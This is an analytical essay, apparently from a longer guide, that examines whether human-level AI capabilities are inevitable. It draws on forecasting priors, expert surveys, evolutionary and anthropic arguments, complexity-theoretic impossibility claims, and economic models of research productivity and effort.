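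A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that AI research has no clear "first trial", that such a trial has no sensible probability, and that the prior is therefore "useless". Davidson's method partly answers this objection. He chose the first-trial probability to fit a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, so dividing the period into months instead of years changes almost nothing. But forecasters still have to make the judgement about the longer period, and Epoch AI noted that the choice of comparable cases greatly affects the results.

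A reader of the EA Forum announcement, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the prior should work equally well for other technologies of the same kind, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had tried to guard against predicting too many such technologies. He supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and judged that the average number to arrive in a decade should be below 0.5. That was one of his reasons for keeping the first-trial probability below 1 in 100. This limits how many technologies the model predicts for any one decade, but the model still predicts that all ten will eventually arrive.

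### The condition in expert surveys

Expert surveys make a similar assumption, partly through their wording. In their question about when AI could do every task, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 is therefore conditional on that assumption. If there were a 10% chance of a disruption that prevented AI from reaching this point by then, the unconditional forecast would be 45%.

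The condition clearly excludes a nuclear war that ends most research. It less clearly excludes a worldwide ban on human-level AI, because physicists and biologists would carry on as before. One respondent might count a ban as a disruption and ignore the possibility, while another might allow for it and give a later date.

The statistical method also assumes that the capability will eventually be achieved. Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of answers and averaged the results. A gamma distribution always rises towards 100%, so the combined forecast does too, even if some respondents thought there was a fair chance that the capability would never be achieved. The date at which the forecast reaches 50% can still be informative, but the later rise towards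 100% doesn't show that experts think success is certain.

### How the forecasts have fared

Davidson calculated in 2021 that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In the simple calendar-year version, six more years without AGI lower the forecast from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026. Progress short of AGI cannot raise either number unless it encourages people to put in more effort. While scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply, Davidson's isolated observer would have learned only that AGI had still not arrived.

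People who could see the progress instead moved their forecasts earlier. In the autumn 2023 survey, the even-chance date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey by the same group a year before. The date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Shifts that large in a single year suggest that the experts had no firm basis for dates so far ahead.

Forecasts for the next year or two are easier to score. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by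 the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it was 94% by September.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to master day-long software tasks sooner than the experts did, so they are no longer the more cautious group on every question.

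These misses are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI progress will be slow. They also count somewhat against the idea that human-level AI is out of reach, since systems have kept passing tests sooner than expected. But questions with an 18-month deadline usually concern foreseeable progress, such as a higher score on an existing test or more revenue from an existing product. Todd's comparison is much weaker evidence about capabilities that nobody yet knows how to approach, which the inevitability argument also covers.

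## What "possible" must mean

Step 1 of the inevitability argument is about the laws of nature, and step 3 is about what researchers can find. People often use "possible" for both, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. The word can stand for four different claims when applied to the system that can do any remote job.

The weakest meaning of "possible" is that the system is logically consistent, so supposing that it exists leads to no contradiction. Some programs that people can describe fail even this test. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, because supposing that such a predictor exists leads to a contradiction.

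A stronger claim is that the system is physically possible, meaning the laws of nature and the available materials permit it. A perpetual-motion machine can be described without contradiction, but it would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

A still stronger claim is that a computer could do the work with feasible resources. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but there are something like 10^120 possible games, so it would never finish choosing its first move. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in an essay that this kind of difficulty also matters to philosophy, though many people regard it as a practical detail. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) uses his essay to make the same case to researchers who study the mind.

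The strongest claim is that the system is reachable, meaning that real researchers could find and build it. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose some list of a trillion weights would turn an existing data centre into a system that can do any remote job. Running the system would be feasible, but someone would still have to find the list. At 16 bits per weight, there are 2^(16 trillion) lists to choose from. Training guides this search by repeatedly changing the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, but nothing guarantees that these changes will end at the right list.

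The inevitability argument needs this last claim, because any chance that a capability is out of reach limits the chance that it ever arrives. But the usual evidence, that no law of physics forbids the capability or that human brains already have it, supports only physical possibility. Bostrom's conjecture also defines "possible" in the physical sense, so he had to allow for capabilities that are possible but too difficult.

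### The human brain as an existence proof

Human brains already do remote jobs, which settles physical possibility for anyone who does not think that the mind depends on something outside physics.

The brain also gives some support to the claim about feasible resources. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. A digital computer might need far more power for the same work, depending on how much of the detail inside a neuron matters. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) reports that simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the realistic one. With just under 10^11 neurons, a whole brain would take about 10^14 FLOPS on the simple model and 10^17 on the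 realistic one. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. So unless the finest details matter, computing power is not the main obstacle.

Engineers have working examples in human brains, but they lack the design they would need to make one: how the neurons connect, how strongly, and how the connections change as a person learns a job.

Some critics reject even the first step from brains to computers. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour nobody can model, with or without computers. A common reply is that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith think this reply has serious problems. But even if they are right about simulation, their conclusion does not follow for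 the remote-work system. An accountant copes with clients, laws and markets that nobody can model exactly. A machine that took over the job would have to cope about as well, which it could do without predicting what any particular accountant would do.

### From evolution to engineering

Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers gave a version with two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, we probably can too, before long. The argument relies on a search having produced brains, not just on brains existing, so if it works, it supports reachability.

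Shulman and Bostrom split the argument from evolution into two versions. In one, engineers would use computers to rerun the kind of search that evolution carried out. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals, mostly insects, have about 10^25 neurons, and that nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Simulating all that neural activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS. Even a century of hardware improvement at the historical rate would not close the gap between a 2012 supercomputer and that requirement. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence and leaving out, for instance, the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25, and they doubted that this version could succeed.

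The other version says that if evolution found human intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem cannot be all that hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method, whether or not they copy evolution. This assumes that whatever is fairly easy for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this assumption has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and that someone with enough faith in engineers would not need evolution as evidence at all.

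### We would see success either way

Both versions also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's main point is that evolution's success on Earth may be worthless as evidence for this assumption. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life produced intelligence, every civilisation would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where it failed have no one to observe the failure.

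How much this weakens the argument depends on how observers should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main answers with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

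Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 1 in 100. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for a world with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

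The self-indication assumption makes the case for AI very strong. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who began undecided between the two scenarios would end up thinking the easy one 10^1000 times as likely, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence against it. Many people find this suspicious. Even more strangely, anyone who accepts the assumption and gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must conclude that there certainly are.

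Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from our existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved among its ancestors, whether that was easy or hard. Evolutionary history can still help, since this observation selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and elephants became clever on separate branches too. So evolving a fairly capable brain from a very simple nervous system probably didn't take great luck.

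This leaves several gaps. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, so that step could have depended on luck. No other evolutionary branch has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented that by wiping out their closest relatives and becoming the dominant tool-users. An octopus brain might also work in a way that cannot scale up, just as a chess program cannot be scaled up to do accounting.

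The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence required few hard steps, meaning steps that would each take longer, on average, than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the people who succeed. Among those people, a lock that takes 100 hours on average looks no slower than one that takes a single hour, so we cannot judge how hard each step was. But we can put a rough upper limit on their number, because the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, with about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves this early is about (4.5/5.6)^n. That is about one in five for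 seven hard steps, but about three in ten billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and almost certainly no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

A few hard steps would still be enough to make intelligence extremely rare, and the physicist Brandon Carter argued that it probably is. We have no reason to expect that intelligence typically takes about as long to evolve as a planet lasts. If it typically took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. So it probably takes much longer, and intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck.

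Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection does not defeat the evolutionary argument, which still has moderate support under the self-sampling assumption. That seems fair, but the support is only for the claim that evolution's task was manageable. The premise about engineers remains open, and the best evidence for it now comes from AI research, which has already produced systems that do part of the work in question.

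### A theorem about learning from people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building a computer system that thinks like a human is intractable. The paper accepts that human thought may be a form of computation, but denies that this makes such a system practical to build.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour, where each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it, b. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, such that:

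Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, it is 1%. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that figure by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Her method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

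This standard is very low, yet van Rooij and colleagues argue that no tractable method can meet it. A method is tractable if the time it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They conclude that real engineers, who work under worse conditions than Dr Ingenia, face a task at least as hard.

The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random pairs, each consisting of a bit string x and a single bit y. The puzzle guarantees that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true.

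If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, we could give it the pairs from the puzzle, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the program it produced on new pairs. The program should beat chance if a perfect predictor exists, and cannot if none exists, so the method would solve the puzzle quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this type of puzzle is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

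The result relies here on the unproved assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe this. The assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which covers only algorithms that make no random choices.

If the theorem applied to real AI research, growing effort would be close to useless. Suppose, for example, that the computation needed for learning doubled with each extra bit in the description of a situation. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second could handle 60 bits in about a second, but would need 40,000 years for 100 bits. If research effort grew by 5% a year, it would double about every 14 years, and each doubling would allow one more bit.

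Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is far from inevitable and that any systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses D for two things. In the description of Dr Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the formal proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. To solve the puzzle, Dr Ingenia's method would have to work on whatever pairs the puzzle supplied. These need not resemble human behaviour, so a method might learn very well from people and still fail on the puzzle.

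Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, someone learning to predict how people play chess can rule out every illegal move. If the behaviour were instead generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, a computer could produce samples quickly, but no known method could learn from them. The proof shows that some distributions are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that the distribution of human behaviour is one of them.

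Guerzhoy also makes the point by parody, replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, although computers have done this well since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

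Before Guerzhoy wrote, van Rooij had stressed that the theorem covers only distributions from which a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too few distributions, since ones like the distribution based on a hash function easily meet it. This part of his criticism looks decisive. A problem can be intractable in general while the cases people care about are easy. For example, no known method can quickly decide whether an arbitrary set of logical conditions can all hold at once, but fast methods exist when each condition involves only two variables.

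To repair the proof, someone would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because without one they could not prove anything about its distribution. They would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some problems than at others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every design that might suit that behaviour equally well.

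Another possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some part of human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts the premise, since people have little working memory and need pen and paper for anything long. Learning would be easier if the training data included what they wrote down. Without those notes, the problem would be hard for an uninteresting reason, just as it is hard to predict coded messages without ever seeing the key.

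Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is reachable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he accepts that people might never find a learning method with the right biases. So a defender of the inevitability argument has no reason from the theorem to raise the probability that the remote-work system is out of reach, and no reason from Guerzhoy's reply to lower it.

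### What AI systems have done since

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and they predict human replies far better than chance, so they appear to meet the standard that van Rooij and colleagues set. This cannot refute the theorem, which describes how the computing resources needed grow as situations become longer without limit, because no finite set of results can test that. But it does suggest that human behaviour is one of the easier distributions to learn, at least for situations of the length that people deal with.

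Recent work in mathematics has made it harder to maintain that the systems only look capable, as the word "decoys" implies. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first AI proof that the top journal in mathematics would probably have published if people had found it without AI.

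On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The model had tried about 4,000 major problems, so it produced nothing publishable on roughly nine out of ten. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic followed with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

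These results also weaken one of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising test scores partly because test questions leak into training data, but an answer that nobody had found cannot have leaked. They could still reply that mathematics is a closed world with exact rules, while their argument is about open-ended environments, where the past is a poor guide to what comes next. Remote work is somewhere in between. The best AI agent's 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index is evidence that AI can do some of this work, but the projects it fails on may include some that are hard for the reason Landgrebe and Smith give.

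The inevitability argument is about capabilities, so it doesn't require AI systems to think like people. A machine that could do every remote job would qualify even if its methods were nothing like a person's. Van Rooij and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists, ask instead whether AI can reproduce human cognition.

### The exponent that was not 2

People have been wrong about what is possible in both directions, sometimes about the same problem. One example is multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that most AI computation works on. The textbook method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), people thought for centuries that no method could be faster. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two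 matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but instead found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81.

That raised the question of how far the exponent could fall. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries and a method has to produce them all. Over the following decades researchers brought it down to 2.371339, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. Alman and Li (2026), writing before the question was settled, called this a frequent conjecture and noted that no lower limit above 2 was known. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" in the conjecture. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument on either side.

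In October 2026 OpenAI's models found a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, gave their own version of the proof and showed that its ingredients could not produce a lower exponent. It was still possible that a completely different method could, until OpenAI proved on 24 November that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

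Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the idea behind the proof. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

Therefore no amount of research will find a method with an exponent of 2. If we ignore constant factors, the best possible method takes ten times as many operations as an n^2 method when n is 10,000, and a hundred times as many when n is 100 million. A method with an exponent of 2 fails the weakest of the four tests, since supposing that it exists leads to a contradiction, yet experts had no way to see this for more than fifty years. The record of progress would also have misled them, because an exponent that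 fell from 3 to 2.81 and then to 2.37 looked as if it was heading for 2. Anyone who used that trend to estimate the yearly chance of reaching 2 would have got a positive number, when the true chance was zero. Similarly, a score that rises every year on a test of remote work doesn't show where the rise will stop.

The result does little damage to AI research, however, and Maier notes that it does not change practical computing. Faster chips speed up matrix multiplication whatever the exponent is. This fits Bostrom's point that when one technology hits a limit, people can often get the capability another way.

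### Go, and proofs that seemed hopeless

The opposite mistake is to call something out of reach shortly before someone does it. In July 1997, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and Go programs then lost to ordinary amateurs. Less than nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A forecast of a century or more puts a capability out of reach for everyone then working on it, even though Hut did not say "never".

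The matrix multiplication proof is a more recent case. Before November 2026, nobody could prove that the exponent was above 2. Aaronson writes that he never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, a problem open since the 1970s. He was recalling his view after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand. Still, he is a leading expert on this kind of problem, and an AI system found the proof within two months of finding the matching method. He now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. That would strengthen the case for the assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, but it would not answer Guerzhoy's objection, which holds even if the assumption is true.

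These cases do not show which mistake is more common. A single success can refute a claim that something is out of reach, as AlphaGo's did. Confirming such a claim is much harder, because success can follow decades of failure. It takes a proof of impossibility, like the one for matrix multiplication, and nobody has anything comparable for the remote-work system.

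## Whether effort continues and keeps pace with difficulty

A field can grow every year and still fail if its problems get harder faster than it grows. In the last row of the hazard table, for example, the chance of success per researcher-year fell 8% a year while effort grew only 5%. Economists have measured a similar quantity in older fields, the progress each researcher produces, in units such as transistors or crop yields.

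### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known measurements are those of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the growth rate that a field achieves, divided by the number of researchers who achieve it:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For the US economy, they calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so a general pay rise does not count as extra research. Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If it were, a fixed number of researchers could keep a field growing by the same percentage forever.

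Computer chips show that steady progress can require growing effort. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows around 35% a year. The pace hardly changed for nearly half a century, but sustaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

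The other cases look similar:

| Field | Average fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% |
| Reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease | About 5% |
| US firms | About 10% |
| The whole US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

The data on firms are weaker evidence than the case studies, but they reduce the concern that the economists happened to choose fields in decline. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sampled firms.

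Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23. They used figures for the whole economy because productivity could fall in each field without falling overall, if people keep inventing new technologies as old ones stop improving. Electricity, for example, replaced steam power, and the semiconductor came later. The growth rate fell by less than half, so most of the drop in productivity comes from adding researchers without raising growth. The figures leave out research done abroad, and economic growth is a crude measure of new ideas, but neither problem seems big enough to explain a 41-fold fall.

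Suppose the chance of achieving an AI capability followed the same pattern. Effort would grow 4.3% a year, as US research effort did, and the chance per unit of effort would fall 5.1% a year. A hazard rate that started at 1% a year would then decline by 0.8% a year, and the capability would have about a 71% chance of ever being achieved.

That calculation assumes that research gets harder simply because time passes. Bloom and colleagues suggest instead that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and every advance makes the next one harder. If that is right, a field that slows down also gets harder more slowly, and difficulty can't keep rising if progress stops. The inevitability argument is much stronger under this explanation than if difficulty rises with time alone.

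### An odd baseline

Constant exponential growth is a demanding standard for research productivity. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over that time, so measured by transistors added per chip each year, each researcher is now nearly 60,000 times as productive as at the start.

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, because ideas have no natural unit. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The 18-fold figure therefore doesn't prove that chip researchers have become less effective.

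Whether a capability arrives depends on how much more research it requires and whether people will ever do that much. The unit used to measure progress affects neither. If a system needs a chip with a trillion transistors, engineers have to do the same amount of research to make one whether they count transistors or doublings.

### Knowledge as a threshold

Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors, uses an equation for this that also lies behind Davidson's forecasts, in slightly different notation:

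dA/dt = a L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of knowledge, L is the number of researchers, and a is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of their work overlaps and the speed of progress less than doubles. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, they don't get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth in knowledge.

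Jones has used a β of 3 for the US economy, which means that each doubling of knowledge cuts research productivity to an eighth of what it was. For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while density grew 35% a year. This implies a much lower β of about 0.2, so each doubling of density cut productivity by only about 13%.

Now treat a capability as something that arrives when A passes a threshold. Multiplying the equation by A^(β−1) and adding up over time gives:

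A(T)^β = A(0)^β + βa ∫₀ᵀ L^λ dt

The left side depends only on how much people know, and the right side on how much research they have done. Reaching any threshold therefore takes a finite amount of research. A larger β increases that amount, often enormously, but never makes it infinite. The capability arrives if total research ever reaches that amount.

The table shows how long this takes if A starts at 1 and initially grows 2% a year, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

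| Number of researchers | Knowledge doubles after | Grows tenfold after | Grows a hundredfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5% a year | 38 years | 135 years | 273 years |
| Grows 1% a year | 77 years | 512 years | 1,202 years |
| Constant | 117 years | 16,650 years | 17 million years |
| Falls 1% a year | Never | Never | Never |

A constant number of researchers passes every threshold in the end, but 17 million years is longer than anyone should count on research lasting.

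Nobody knows the threshold for the remote-work system, so a forecaster might follow Davidson and assume that every 1% rise in knowledge (A) has the same chance of producing it. If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year, the chance that the system has been produced reaches 50% once knowledge has quadrupled. That takes 80 years if the number of researchers grows 5% a year, and 1,050 years if it stays constant. In the hazard model where the work never got harder, the chance reached 50% after 69 years.

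These results depend on an equation with no upper limit on A, but some kinds of progress do have a limit. For example, OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot fall below 9/4, however many people work on it. If the knowledge a capability requires has a limit below the threshold, the capability is out of reach and the equation is the wrong model. The equation also treats knowledge as a single quantity, as if progress in one part of AI always helped with every other part.

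### If the number of researchers falls

The last row of the table comes from Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), a paper about falling populations. In many countries people have too few children to replace themselves. If that continued worldwide, the number of people available to do research would eventually shrink. Suppose that it shrinks at a steady rate n, and that knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate g. The highest level that knowledge can ever reach is then:

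(1 + βg/(λn))^(1/β)

With g = 2%, n = 1%, β = 3 and λ = 1, knowledge never exceeds the cube root of 7, or about 1.91, times today's level, even though research never stops. A workforce that shrinks 1% a year forever will do only as much work in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years, so it can't reach any threshold that requires more work than that. If, as before, each 1% rise in knowledge has the same chance of producing the remote-work system, the chance that it ever arrives is about 28%.

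The ceiling is low because β is high. With figures like those for chips (initial growth of 35% a year and a β of 0.2), the same shrinking workforce could still achieve 15 more doublings, a roughly 33,000-fold gain. So a falling population would be a serious obstacle if AI research resembles the economy as a whole, but a minor one if it resembles chip design.

In any case, the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would not begin to decline until the mid-2080s, after peaking at about 10.3 billion. AI research employs a tiny share of the population and could go on growing for a long time by recruiting from other work, though not forever. If the population later settled at a lower level, total research would again grow without limit and would eventually be enough to reach every threshold.

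### Trends and laws

People who argue that every possible capability is inevitable assume that AI research will keep growing because it has grown so far. The philosopher Karl Popper criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend describes what has happened at a particular time and place and lasts only as long as the circumstances that produce it. Popper's example was population growth, which might go on for centuries and then reverse within a decade. He thought that people who predict the course of history often mistake trends for laws. Despite its name, Moore's law is a trend by this standard, and it lasted because companies kept hiring more researchers.

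Popper thought trends could be useful for prediction. He advised finding out which conditions a trend depends on and asking whether they will last.

AI research has been growing. Davidson put the growth in the number of researchers at 11% a year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and more than 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 9% a year. It put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024. The computing power used to train leading models has grown much faster than the number of researchers or papers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

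Spending on the largest AI training runs cannot keep growing at its recent rate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that trend continued, a single run would cost more than the world's current annual economic output by about 2041.

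Electricity and chips could run short before money. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) identified electricity and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits on the size of training runs. It still concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model using 10,000 times as much computing power as was used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

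These limits would make research level off, not end. The equation allows for that, so a capability would still arrive, but later, perhaps much later. The limits are a bigger problem for a forecast about the next twenty years, because it often relies on the recent growth in computing power continuing for most of that time.

### The AI winters

Effort can also collapse. AI research has been through at least two "winters," periods when funding and interest fell sharply.

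The first AI winter came after early promises went unmet. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government cut most of its funding for the research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British universities lost their funding for AI research. The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, and found them expensive to maintain. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government attempt to build intelligent computers, ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

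Research continued through the AI winters. In 1989, during the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using a method that today's systems still rely on. In the equation, a winter delays each threshold until researchers make up the work that would otherwise have been done. If a field growing 11% a year lost nine tenths of its researchers, it would return to its size of 22 years earlier, which would be a disaster for those involved but would still leave many people at work.

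The winters are still weak evidence that AI research always recovers. There have been only two major ones, and people call a slump a winter because research recovered afterward, so the term leaves out fields that never did. Research also depends more on companies now than it did in 1973, so a long period of disappointing profits could do more damage than a hostile report to a research council. But AI products now have far more paying customers than expert systems ever had, and some of that revenue would keep coming in after a crash.

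A nuclear war or another catastrophe could end research altogether. The hazard model represented this kind of event as a rival hazard. Governments might also halt research deliberately.

### When AI does the research

Jones's ceiling depends on counting only human researchers. If AI systems can do research, L can grow while the human population shrinks, because a company can run more copies of a model by buying more computers. Limits on electricity, chips and money then matter more, because they determine how many copies the company can run.

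*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers whether progress would speed up or die down if AI systems could do all AI research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the report, and Davidson also worked on the forecasts discussed earlier. The report assumes that the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software, such as improved training methods.

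Jones's equation gives a rough answer. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = a A^(1+λ−β)

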